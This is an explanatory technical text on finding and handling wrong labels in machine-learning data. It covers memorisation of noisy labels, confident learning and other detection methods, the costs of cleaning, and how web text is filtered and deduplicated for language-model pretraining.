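A model can learn the wrong label even when the overall rate of wrong labels is low. If these night photographs make up 10% of a dataset and all other labels are correct, only 6% of the labels are wrong. A perfect classifier then has a measured error of 6%. A classifier that calls every tiger at night a cheetah disagrees with only 40% of the night labels, so its measured error is 4%, although its true error is 10%. Because training minimizes measured error, it will push the model toward the second classifier.

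Deliberate errors can do more damage than random ones, even when there are fewer of them. Kearns and Li established that no learning method can guarantee a true error below ε against an attacker who controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples and can replace both the input and the label. For a target of 10%, that share is one example in eleven, or about 9%. Diochnos gives a short proof, which works as follows for that target. Suppose one kind of input makes up 10% of cases, and the attacker always submits that kind of input with the wrong label. Honest examples of it make up 10% of the other ten elevenths, which is also one eleventh of the data. The right and wrong labels for that input are then equally common, so a learner can't tell which is right, however much data it has. By contrast, enough data can overcome random label flips at any rate below one half.

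### Memorisation

The guarantee for random flips depends on a limited choice of rules, and a large neural network has no such limit in practice. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that standard networks can fit an entire dataset even when its labels are random. A network that can match any labelling of n examples can behave in at least 2ⁿ different ways. If 2ⁿ replaces H in Diochnos's bound, the number of examples required always exceeds n, so the guarantee never applies. The lowest training error no longer identifies a good model either, because a network that has memorised every label, including the wrong ones, has a training error of zero.

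Yet networks often predict well despite noisy labels. *ChronoSelect* (2025) traces the usual explanation to Arpit and colleagues, who found in 2017 that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and only later fit the noisy labels. A plausible reason is that correctly labelled images of tigers all change the network in much the same way, while random errors change it in many different ways that largely cancel out. Once the network handles the correct examples well, they stop changing it, and most of the remaining changes come from the wrong labels.

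Recent experiments have found the same sequence. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) followed multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, through 200 passes over data with between 20% and 80% of the labels corrupted. After five passes, the networks still predicted the correct label for 96% of the mislabelled examples when 20% of labels were corrupted, and for 83% when 80% were. The correct label can still be the most common one at 80% corruption if the wrong labels are scattered over several classes. Memorisation began between about the tenth and twelfth passes and was half complete by about the twentieth. By the end, the networks reproduced 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

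The models' accuracy on correctly labelled test data peaked between the third and sixth passes through the training data and then declined. Stopping at the peak would have avoided most of the harm. If the label errors are random, a developer can find the peak without clean labels, because accuracy on enough held-out examples with the same kind of noise still ranks the versions of the model correctly. If the errors are systematic, that accuracy may peak at the wrong point.

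Memorising wrong labels does not always make a model worse on new cases. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined models trained on additions, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct answer is 5485). By step 4,000, the models gave the correct answers to nearly all the mislabelled sums, though they had never seen those answers in training. They later memorised the wrong answers but still solved new sums almost perfectly. Addition follows an exact rule, which may make it easier for a model to store exceptions without disturbing the rule, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

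Networks can also fit wrong labels before right ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), two-layer networks learning modular arithmetic (sums that wrap round, like hours on a clock) did so under full-batch training, which computes each adjustment from the whole dataset instead of from small random batches. A three-layer network did the same on MNIST's handwritten digits. The gap between fitting wrong and right labels was wider when wrong labels were rarer, which is the more common situation in practice. The paper suggests that a single wrongly labelled example can influence the adjustments more than a single correctly labelled one. Most large networks are trained on small batches, so this result limits the rule that networks learn patterns first but doesn't refute it. It still matters because many methods for handling noisy labels assume that networks learn clean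 examples earlier, as *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) points out.

### "From Garbage to Gold"

Errors in a model's inputs can be easier to overcome than errors in its labels. In *From Garbage to Gold*, Lee-St. John, Lawson and Piechowski-Jozwiak (2026) argue that a model can predict accurately from many error-prone inputs, and that adding inputs sometimes helps more than cleaning a few. Their theory concerns tabular data, such as hospital records, where each row is a patient and each column an input.

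The theory assumes that a few hidden causes drive both the inputs and the outcome. A hidden disease, for example, may raise a patient's blood pressure, alter several blood tests and increase the risk of a stroke. Each recorded input is an unreliable clue to the disease for two reasons. Someone may have recorded it wrongly, which the researchers call predictor error. Even an accurate record can mislead, because not everyone with the disease has high blood pressure and some people without it do, which the researchers call structural uncertainty.

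Cleaning removes recording errors, but it can't make a sign match the disease more often. Suppose half of all patients have the disease, each sign matches its presence or absence in 70% of patients, and clerks record each sign correctly 75% of the time. A recorded sign then matches the disease in 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60% of patients. Perfect cleaning raises this to 70%. A majority vote among five clean signs identifies the disease correctly 84% of the time, but a vote among 101 uncleaned signs does so about 98% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that clean records of all 101 signs would be better still, but their argument is for cases where cleaning everything would cost too much.

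The result depends on strong assumptions. The hidden causes must be few, and each combination of them must produce a distinguishable pattern in the inputs. For any given combination of causes, the signs and the recording errors must vary independently of one another. The model must also be flexible enough to use combinations of inputs, and it needs data from enough patients to learn how the hidden causes affect the outcome.

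Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If one faulty machine shifts a hundred blood tests together, combining the tests reproduces the fault instead of cancelling it. Lee-St. John and colleagues therefore suggest that 100 sensors from ten manufacturers may be safer than 100 from one, even if the individual sensors are worse. They also hypothesise that a flexible model could learn a shared fault as if it were one more hidden cause. They analyse a milder problem too, in which some patients' records come from a process with different error rates. If this affects only a limited number of inputs, adding enough unaffected ones overcomes it. But if it affects inputs throughout the dataset, some uncertainty remains unless the affected patients can be identified from the data.

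The main real-world evidence comes from Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, where a model predicted patients' first stroke or heart attack. It covered 588,105 patients over 66 months and used several thousand inputs from the hospital's records, with no manual cleaning. Lee-St. John and colleagues report that it performed significantly better than they would have expected from the standard risk model. That comparison does not show how much better the new model would have performed if the same inputs had been cleaned. They also developed their theory to explain this result, so the result is not an independent test of the theory. Their paper also simulates the main mechanisms, including diminishing returns from each further input, but the simulation is built on the theory's assumptions and cannot show how often hospital data meets them.

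The argument applies much less to labels, because a patient may have thousands of overlapping inputs but only one recorded outcome, and nothing else in the row can offset an error in that outcome. Lee-St. John and colleagues do link their theory to benign overfitting, in which a model fits some wrong labels without predicting noticeably worse on new cases. Having many inputs with independent errors can let a model fit a wrong label without changing the main pattern it learns. But Lee-St. John and colleagues call this connection a first step and still recommend cleaning labels where outcome errors matter.

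Systematic errors in the outcome are the hardest case. If a hospital's records omit strokes treated at other hospitals, its model has the same flaw as the poaching model, and extra inputs only make it better at predicting recorded strokes. The problem is worse when the same bias affects both inputs and outcomes. People who visit a hospital often have more tests on file and more chances of a diagnosis, so a model can end up predicting who visits often instead of who is ill. Lee-St. John and colleagues call this malignant overfitting.

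## Finding wrong labels in an existing dataset

Few teams can recheck every label in a large dataset, so they use a model's predictions to choose which ones to recheck. The model has usually learned from those same labels, which weakens the check.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes the method that later flagged the errors in ImageNet and other test sets. A model that has memorised a wrong label will reproduce it, so the method evaluates each example with a model that was not trained on it. The developer splits the dataset into, for example, four parts, called folds, and trains four models, each on three of the folds. Each model then assigns probabilities to the examples in the remaining fold.

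Suppose a dataset has 600 photographs labelled "tiger" and 400 labelled "cheetah". For each class, the method takes the examples with that label, averages the probability the models give that class, and uses the average as the class's threshold. If the photographs labelled "tiger" get an average tiger probability of 0.8, the tiger threshold is 0.8. The cheetah threshold might be 0.6 if the models give lower probabilities for cheetahs.

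A photograph labelled "tiger" with a cheetah probability of 0.65 passes the cheetah threshold, so the method counts it as a probable cheetah. A photograph labelled "cheetah" with a tiger probability of 0.7 passes neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count, even though tiger is its most likely class. Having a separate threshold for each class compensates for a model that is overconfident about one class. If an example passes several thresholds, the method chooses the class with the highest probability.

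The counts go into a table of given labels against probable ones:

| Given label | Probably a tiger | Probably a cheetah | Not counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 450 | 50 | 100 | 600 |
| Cheetah | 15 | 285 | 100 | 400 |

The method then assumes that the uncounted photographs in each row divide in the same proportions as the counted ones. That gives 540 tigers and 60 cheetahs among the photographs labelled "tiger", and 20 tigers and 380 cheetahs among those labelled "cheetah". An estimated 80 labels, or 8%, are therefore wrong. The same figures give the flip rates, which developers seldom know but need for the loss corrections of Natarajan and colleagues. An estimated 20 of the 560 tigers (3.6%) and 60 of the 440 cheetahs (13.6%) have the wrong label.

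The developer can remove the 65 photographs that the method counted under a different class from their label. Or they can remove 80, the estimated number of wrong labels, by taking from each class the photographs whose given label got the lowest probability. This removes more cheetah photographs than tiger photographs, so Northcutt and colleagues give the remaining cheetah photographs more weight in training. In this example, the weight is 440/380, or 1.16, for cheetahs and 1.04 for tigers. If reviewers are available, the developer can have them relabel the suspect photographs instead of removing them.

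The table can also expose badly chosen classes. On ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so the list of labels is as much at fault as the annotators.

### Two ways it fails

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds exactly the wrong labels under certain conditions, but two of these often fail in practice. One is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Suppose instead that annotators labelled 95% of night-time tiger photos "cheetah". Every fold contains the same mistake, so the models learn it and give these photos a cheetah probability of about 0.95. With a cheetah threshold of 0.9, the method accepts all the wrong labels and flags the 5% that are right.

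The other condition limits how far the model's probabilities can be from their ideal values. In the researchers' example, a photograph of a dog is wrongly labelled "fox". Its ideal dog probability is 0.9, and the dog threshold is 0.8. If the model's estimate is more than 0.1 too low, perhaps because the breed is unfamiliar, the photograph misses the threshold and the wrong label goes undetected. The method also flags a correct label if the model mistakes an odd-looking dog for a fox, because the model's mistakes look the same in the table as an annotator's. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors flagged by confident learning did not closely match the errors people recognised.

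### Loss and training dynamics

Training four models on three quarters of the data each takes about three times as much computation as training one model on all of it. Other methods use less computation because they need only one training run. The simplest ranks examples by their loss, which is 0.1 when the model gives the label a probability of 90% and 2.3 when the probability is 10%. It is hard to choose when to measure the loss, because early in training the model has not learned much, and late in training it has memorised the wrong labels, so their loss is low too.

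Averaging a model's outputs over the whole training run avoids having to choose when to check them. Dataset cartography records the probability that the model gives each example's label on every pass through the data, and treats a low average as a sign of error. Area under the margin does the same with the margin, which is the model's raw score for the given label minus its highest score for any other label. Suppose a tiger mislabelled "cheetah" has margins of −4, −3, 0 and +2 over four passes, while a correctly labelled tiger has +1, +3, +4 and +4. By the last pass the model has memorised the wrong label, so the mislabelled tiger's margin is positive, but its average is still −1.25, compared with +3 for the correctly labelled one. Both methods add little computation to ordinary training, since they only store a few numbers per example on each pass.

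### Influence functions and Data Shapley

A wrong label matters because of what it does to predictions on other cases, and some methods try to measure that effect directly. The obvious test is to retrain the model without the example, but a million examples would then take a million training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result from a single trained model. If training used n examples, removing example z changes the loss on a test case by approximately

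(1/n) ∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ lists how fast the loss on one example changes with each model parameter. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. If the result is negative, removing z would lower the loss, so z may be mislabeled.

H takes the most computation. For a model with a million parameters, it has a trillion entries, so developers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a point where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is rarely true of a large neural network.

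Removing one example at a time can also mislead. If a dataset contains two copies of a useful example, removing either one changes almost nothing, and both look worthless. Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, deals with this by borrowing a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The value of example i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

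V(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the subset S. The sum runs over all subsets that leave out i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets with the same size as S. φᵢ is the average improvement in accuracy from adding example i, with each subset size weighted equally.

In a hypothetical dataset of three examples, A and B have correct labels and C has a wrong one. With no data the model scores 50%. It scores 70% with A or B alone, 40% with C alone, 80% with A and B, 60% with C and either of the others, and 75% with all three. Adding C lowers the score by 10 points when there is no other data, 10 when there is one other example and 5 when there are two, so its value is the average, −8.3. A and B each have a value of 16.7. The three values add up to 25 points, the whole gain from 50% to 75%.

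Twenty examples have more than a million subsets, and each subset needs its own trained model. Practical versions sample subsets at random but still require retraining the model many times. The values also depend on the cases used to measure accuracy. If those cases contain the same mistakes the annotators made, wrong labels that repeat them will look valuable.

### Accuracy on real errors

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared methods that need only a model's outputs during training, which excludes influence functions and Data Shapley. They had each method flag exactly as many examples as there were wrong labels, so a method flagged one correct label for every error it missed. If it missed 30% of the errors, 30% of its flags were on correct labels.

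The table gives the share of real errors missed on three image datasets, one of them with two sets of labels. The share of wrong labels is in brackets.

| Method | Training runs | CIFAR-10N (9%) | CIFAR-10N (40%) | Clothing1M (38%) | Food-101N (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the last pass | 1 | 33.9% | 15.8% | 32.3% | 43.8% |
| Dataset cartography | 1 | 25.2% | 15.4% | 31.6% | 33.1% |
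| Area under the margin | 1 | 23.9% | 13.1% | 29.1% | 37.7% |
| Margin of averaged probabilities | 1 | 23.4% | 12.6% | 28.4% | 35.1% |
| Confident learning, flagged counts | one per fold | 52.5% | 27.8% | 41.6% | 66.3% |
| Confident learning, removal by class | one per fold | 37.4% | 16.5% | 38.4% | 44.7% |

Averaging over the training run worked better than using only the end of the run on all four sets of labels. The best method overall was a new combination by Pickler and colleagues, which averages the probabilities and then takes the margin. Confident learning did worse despite its extra training runs, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage because it determines how many labels to flag and doesn't rank the whole dataset. When the researchers compared the two methods using the number of labels that confident learning flagged, the new method still missed fewer errors, but the gap varied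 widely. The new method missed 50% of errors on Clothing1M and 40% on Food-101N, while confident learning missed 52% and 68%.

Real errors are harder to find than artificial ones. Area under the margin missed 7% of the errors when the researchers changed 20% of CIFAR-10's labels at random, but 24% of the human errors in the cleaner version of CIFAR-10N. That version's lower share of wrong labels may explain some of the difference. But people also tend to mislabel pictures that are hard to recognise, and many of those pictures are also hard for the model to classify.

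Results are worse in object detection, where annotators draw a box around each object and can misplace or forget one. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, report that even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors. They sent the suspected errors to crowd workers as small, quick tasks and still recovered hundreds of errors with much less work than annotating from scratch. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested three published detectors and two simple baselines on real errors, and all five performed poorly compared with earlier results on artificial errors.

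### When most flagged labels are right

Even a detector much more accurate than these can flag mostly good labels, because good labels are so much more common. If 3% of a million examples have wrong labels, 30,000 labels are wrong and 970,000 are good. A detector that catches 80% of the wrong labels and flags 5% of the good ones would flag 24,000 wrong labels and 48,500 good ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

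Filtering still reduces the error rate from 3% to 0.65%, though it also removes 48,500 good examples. The remaining 927,500 labels include 6,000 wrong ones.

A detector that raises too many false alarms to justify automatic deletion can still be a good way to choose which labels people review. ImageNet's expert reviewers took 67 seconds per photograph. At that rate, checking all one million labels would take about 18,600 hours, while checking only the 72,500 flagged ones would take about 1,350.

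### Why rare examples look like errors

The 48,500 good examples lost are more likely to be unusual ones than a random 5% of the good data. Losing a random 5% would do little harm. A white tiger looks unlike the other tigers in a dataset, so a model that has not seen it may give "tiger" a low probability, which confident learning treats as evidence of a wrong label. Class thresholds help when a whole class is rare, but not when a common class includes a rare kind of example.

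In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Feldman argues that a model may have to memorise such examples to be accurate. He measures memorisation by how much more likely the model is to predict an example's label when that example is in the training data. His argument concerns long-tailed data, in which many kinds of case are each rare but together common.

Suppose a fifth of all animal photographs are of 20,000 rare kinds, each making up one photograph in 100,000. In a random training set of 100,000 photographs, about 7,400 of these kinds will appear exactly once. Those kinds will also make up about 7.4% of the photographs the model is later used on. If nothing else in the data reveals the right label for them, a model that does not learn from its single example of each will do badly on all of them.

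Some examples that are the only one of their kind are labelling mistakes, and the model can't distinguish them from valid ones. Memorising a mistake usually harms predictions only on the few cases that resemble it, whereas ignoring a valid example loses the only information about its kind. Memorising them all is therefore better when the tail of rare cases is long enough. Feldman and Zhang later found that removing memorised examples from standard image datasets lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

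An average false-alarm rate can hide the damage to a minority. In the dataset of a million, suppose 9,700 of the correctly labelled examples come from a small group, such as patients with a rare condition, and the detector wrongly flags 40% of them. If it flags 4.6% of the other correctly labelled examples, the overall rate is still 5%. Deleting the flagged examples would cut the group's correctly labelled examples from 9,700 to 5,820. A new detector trained on the remaining data would have fewer examples of the group to learn from, and may flag a larger share of them. Measuring false alarms separately for each group would reveal the problem, but only for groups the developer has recorded.

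### "No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value"

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of cleaning. Its data consists of numbers that the language model GPT-4o extracted from scientific papers, mostly on how strongly a voltage changes the way a crystal bends light. In one case the pipeline recorded 110 for a crystal whose real value was 15.5, because the paper used "110" for the direction of a cut.

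The pipeline extracted 816 values from 43 papers, and automatic checks stopped 402 of them, some because they were out of scope. The researchers then compared 112 accepted values from three papers with reference values and found 30 (27%) defective. Further checks that needed no reference values, such as testing whether a crystal's symmetry allows the reported quantity, caught 21 of the 30. The researchers chose these three dense, older papers as a stress test, so the usual error rate is probably lower.

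To see what such errors do to a model, the researchers needed data in which they knew every error, so they simulated it. They invented 400 materials with about 1,300 reported values and inserted seven kinds of error, including misplaced decimal points and values from the wrong material. They then trained models in several ways and tested them on new materials. With 15% of the values wrong, the average errors, in powers of ten, were:

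| Training method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Only the error-free values | 0.132 |
| All values, ordinary squared loss ("naive") | 0.175 |
| One median value per material | 0.171 |
| All values, robust loss | 0.153 |
| Suspicious values repaired or down-weighted | 0.140 |
| Suspicious values repaired or removed | 0.136 |

An error of 0.132 means a prediction is typically off by a factor of 1.36, and an error of 0.175 means a factor of 1.50. The naive model is less accurate because squared loss magnifies large mistakes. A value wrong by a factor of 1,000 adds as much to the loss as about 5,000 correct values. A robust loss, which grows more slowly for large mistakes, recovered about half of the lost accuracy at this error rate but almost none when 30% of the values were wrong. Taking medians hardly helped, because most materials had only one reported value.

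The detector behind the last two rows of the table combined four checks. With 15% of values wrong, it caught 81% of the errors, and 85% of its flags were right. With 5% wrong, only 55% of its flags were right, which is the base-rate problem again. With no errors, its model-based check still flagged 4.5% of the values, and removing them raised the trained model's average error from 0.132 to 0.139. Cleaning error-free data left a worse model than cleaning data with 15% errors. This may be because the check compares each value's deviation from the prediction with the typical deviation, which is smaller in clean data, so the check becomes stricter.

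The four checks differed in how often their flags were wrong. One tested whether a value satisfied an exact equation linking it to two other reported quantities. Its flags were right 99.8% of the time, but it caught only a third of the errors because most records lacked the other quantities. The model-based check, the equivalent of confident learning for numbers, caught 72% of the errors, and 84% of its flags were right. On the real crystal data, it flagged 20 of 232 values, about half of which were legitimate.

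Exact rules are therefore worth applying first in any field that has them. But they catch only errors someone has anticipated, and writing them is slow. In *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs*, Glock, Wöß and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose a new rule whenever a faulty record gets past the existing ones, then discard rules that are wrong or redundant. In one of their examples, from the Austrian postal service, confusing the cities of Linz and Lienz can lead to failed deliveries.

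The simulation compares the methods under assumptions that favour the model-based check, because the invented materials are easier to predict than real ones. Manoj and colleagues point out that its percentages are not forecasts for other datasets.

### Deleting, repairing or down-weighting

What to do with a flagged example depends largely on how often the flags are right. In the dataset of a million examples, 24,000 of the 72,500 flags were right. The table compares five treatments, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes and that automatic relabelling always finds the right label when the old one was wrong. An example down-weighted to one third counts as a third of an example.

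| Treatment of the flagged examples | Wrong labels left | Good labels left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 30,000 | 970,000 | 3.0% |
| Delete them | 6,000 | 921,500 | 0.65% |
| Give them a weight of one third | 14,000 | 937,700 | 1.5% |
| Relabel them automatically | 54,500 | 945,500 | 5.5% |
| Have people review them | 6,000 | 994,000 | 0.6% |

Automatic relabelling makes this dataset worse, because it fixes 24,000 wrong labels but changes 48,500 correct ones. It can reduce the number of wrong labels only if more than half of the flags are right. Even then, it may replace one wrong label with another, and about half of the wrong ImageNet labels had no agreed replacement.

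Repair works much better when the correction can be inferred from the error. If several papers report a value near 20 and one reports 2,000, someone has probably misplaced a decimal point. Manoj and colleagues divided or multiplied such values by the apparent power of ten, which brought 92% of them within about 26% of the true value. The other 8% had a different error that looked like a misplaced decimal point. The researchers therefore store each repair as a proposal beside the original value, so a later check can reverse it.

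Deletion is simplest, and in the simulation it gave slightly better results than down-weighting, 0.136 against 0.140. Both of those models also used the repaired values, so the numbers don't show how well either treatment works alone. Down-weighting gives each value a weight of 1/S² once its suspicion score S exceeds the flagging threshold of 1, so a score of 2 reduces the weight to a quarter and a score of 10 reduces it to a hundredth. For images, another option is to discard the suspect label but keep the picture, which the model can still use to learn what animals look like.

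The choice matters most to someone looking for extreme values. When 15% of the simulated values were wrong, 89% of the twenty largest were errors, so a search for the best material would have started with them. Cleaning reduced that share to 1%. But the model also predicts truly exceptional materials badly, so automatic deletion could remove the material the search was meant to find. Manoj and colleagues therefore don't delete any value based on the model's predictions alone. They send the flagged values to a reviewer, or give them less weight when nobody has time to review them.

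## Filtering web text before language-model training

The methods for finding wrong labels need a label to compare with a model's prediction. A web page has none, so the developers of a language model have to decide from the text itself whether the page is worth training on. There are billions of pages, so human review is impractical and even a little computation per page adds up to a large total.

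### From web page to plain text

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes one pipeline in unusual detail. The pipeline starts from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, the archive that probably carried "vegetative electron microscopy" into language models, and produces FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). To choose the steps, the researchers trained more than 70 small models (1.71 billion parameters) on different versions of the data, kept everything else the same, and compared the models on eight standard tests.

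Common Crawl stores each web page's code, which often includes menus, cookie notices and buttons around the main text. It also supplies a plain-text version, but that keeps much of the menu text. Penedo and colleagues ran their own extraction program on the page code instead, and the resulting models scored higher. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, measured the same effect with CORE, an average over 22 tests scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. Models trained on Common Crawl's plain text scored 20.7, and models trained on the output of two extraction programs scored 24.1 and 24.5.

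The FineWeb pipeline then drops pages from a list of adult sites and keeps only pages that a language classifier scores at least 0.65 for English. Further rules remove pages with too much repetition or an odd form, such as very few ordinary words. These steps left 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates left 56% of those tokens (20 trillion), and a last set of rules left 75% of the remainder (15 trillion).

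Penedo and colleagues took some of those last rules from C4, the older web dataset. They left out its strictest rule, which deletes every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark. That rule gave the biggest gain of any C4 rule on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. To find rules that would remove less text, they compared more than 50 statistics between a better and a worse version of the same snapshot. They drew up 16 rules from the comparison, trained models on the output of each, and kept three. A page fails if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%. The tiger article would pass all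 three, but an accurate list of tiger reserves, one to a line, would probably fail.

### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash

Other sites may have copied the tiger article and changed a few words, so a search for identical pages would miss the copies. Comparing every pair of pages is impractical, because a billion pages form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. MinHash avoids comparing every pair by giving each page a short fingerprint that similar pages are likely to share.

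The program first lists every run of five consecutive words on a page. The similarity s of two pages is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs on the two pages together. Suppose a site copies a 500-word article and changes 14 words scattered through it. The article has 496 runs, and each changed word alters five of them, so the two pages share 426. They have 566 different runs between them, so s is 426/566, or about 0.75.

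A hash function then turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The program keeps only the smallest number from each page. Each of the 566 runs is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two pages' smallest numbers match if that run is on both pages, so the chance of a match is s.

Many unrelated pages would match on a single hash function, so FineWeb uses 112 of them, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. With r hashes in a group, the whole group matches with probability sʳ. All k groups fail to match with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵏ, so

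probability of catching a pair = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵏ

For the copied article, 0.75⁸ is about 0.10, and the chance that all 14 groups fail is about 0.90¹⁴, or 0.23. MinHash therefore catches the pair about 77% of the time. The probability rises steeply around that similarity:

| Similarity s | Probability of catching the pair |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
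| 0.9 | 99.96% |

The program can sort the pages by each group's eight numbers, which puts matching pages next to each other, so it never has to compare the rest. It also clusters pages that are connected by a chain of matches, so if pages A and B both match page C, all three go into one cluster even if A and B don't match each other. The pipeline keeps one randomly chosen page from each cluster.

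Removing more duplicates does not always help. Penedo and colleagues first ran MinHash across all 96 snapshots together, which left only 4 trillion tokens, and the resulting model was barely better than one trained with the duplicates left in. This process removed about 90% of one snapshot from 2013. They trained one model on what was left of that snapshot and another on the removed text, which they first deduplicated separately. The model trained on the removed text did better. The remaining text had more advertisements and lists of keywords, probably because good pages stay online and turn up again in later snapshots, while junk often appears only once. Running MinHash on each snapshot separately worked much better. The researchers suggest that most of the benefit comes from removing huge clusters, with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing small clusters can do harm.

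The number of copies of a document can even serve as a sign of its quality. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained a family of French and English models using English web data that had been deduplicated with MinHash across all its snapshots, which removed 80% of it. They then repeated each surviving document in training according to how many copies it had originally had.

### Building a quality classifier

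None of these rules can distinguish the tiger article from a fluent advertisement for tiger-print curtains. To do that, developers train a classifier to score every page, then keep the highest-scoring pages. The classifiers differ mainly in where the standard for a good page comes from.

Li, Fang and colleagues trained a very simple program, fastText, to distinguish about 200,000 good documents from about 200,000 random web pages by their words and pairs of neighbouring words. Their good documents came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers largely written by language models, and from popular posts on ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Earlier developers had used Wikipedia or books. Li, Fang and colleagues call the filtered dataset DCLM-Baseline. The table shows how the choice of good documents and the share of pages kept affected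 models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 138 billion tokens. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25%.

| Good documents | Pages kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
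| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |

The MMLU scores are too close to chance to be informative, but the CORE scores differ clearly. RefinedWeb, an existing dataset built using rules and duplicate removal but no quality classifier, scored 36.9 at the same size. A classifier trained on Wikipedia may therefore have been no better than no classifier at all.

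Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu by selecting pages from FineWeb for their educational value. They had Llama 3 score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, adding points for each criterion a page met. The prompt focused on primary and middle school material, because the model might otherwise have given higher scores to abstracts of research papers. Running Llama 3 on all of FineWeb would have cost far too much, so they trained a small model on 410,000 of the scores to predict the rest. Even this took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. They kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens.

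The small model got an F1 score of 82% on the 50,000 scored pages held back for testing. F1 combines the model's purity with the share of good pages it accepted, and a page counted as good if Llama 3 gave it at least 3. The test therefore treats any systematic error in Llama 3's scores as correct, just as a test set labelled by annotators treats their shared mistakes as correct.

In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) group similar documents into a tree of clusters and have a language model score a sample from each cluster, without using the small model. They keep the whole cluster if nearly all of the sample is good, discard it if nearly all of the sample is bad, and otherwise split it and sample again. Their models did better than ones trained on data from FineWeb-Edu-style selection, but they call the comparison inconclusive because the two methods used different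 language models as judges.

### The gains at fixed compute

Researchers measure a classifier's effect by training models of the same size on the same number of tokens, varying only the text. Penedo and colleagues compared FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu, its classifier-filtered subset, using 350 billion tokens from each. Filtering raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

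Li, Fang and colleagues compared eight datasets at a smaller scale, training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens. Rules and duplicate removal alone gave a CORE score of 27.5, and adding the fastText classifier raised it to 30.2. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful instead gave 28.6. Keeping the pages that other pages link to most gave 26.1, which is worse than no further selection. The researchers could not explore how much scores vary between repeated runs, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

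They also compared DCLM-Baseline with FineWeb-Edu by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 280 billion tokens. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 48.9 on CORE and 50.8% on MMLU, against 41.9 and 37.3% for FineWeb-Edu. The two papers run MMLU with different software and settings, so scores are comparable only within each paper. DCLM-Baseline was weaker in mathematics and programming, which its makers had not targeted. In all of these comparisons, more text was available than the model needed, and the benefit of filtering can shrink or reverse with larger training budgets.

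### CuraWeb, a 2026 pipeline

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, argue that pipelines like these throw away too much. Their own pipeline, built at the Chinese company Meituan, covers twelve years of Common Crawl and reports the number of documents left after each stage:

| Stage | Documents left (billions) | Share of previous stage kept |
|---|---|---|
| Before removing exact copies | 184.9 | |
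| Removing exact copies | 41.4 | 22% |
| Blocking spam and adult sites | 39.1 | 94% |
| Rules on form and repetition | 34.2 | 87% |
| Minimum quality scores | 23.2 | 68% |
| MinHash | 8.0 | 34% |
| Removing pages with the same meaning | 6.4 | 81% |

Only 3.5% of the documents are left at the end, and most of those removed are copies. The researchers then sample from the remaining documents to make a dataset of 2 trillion tokens.

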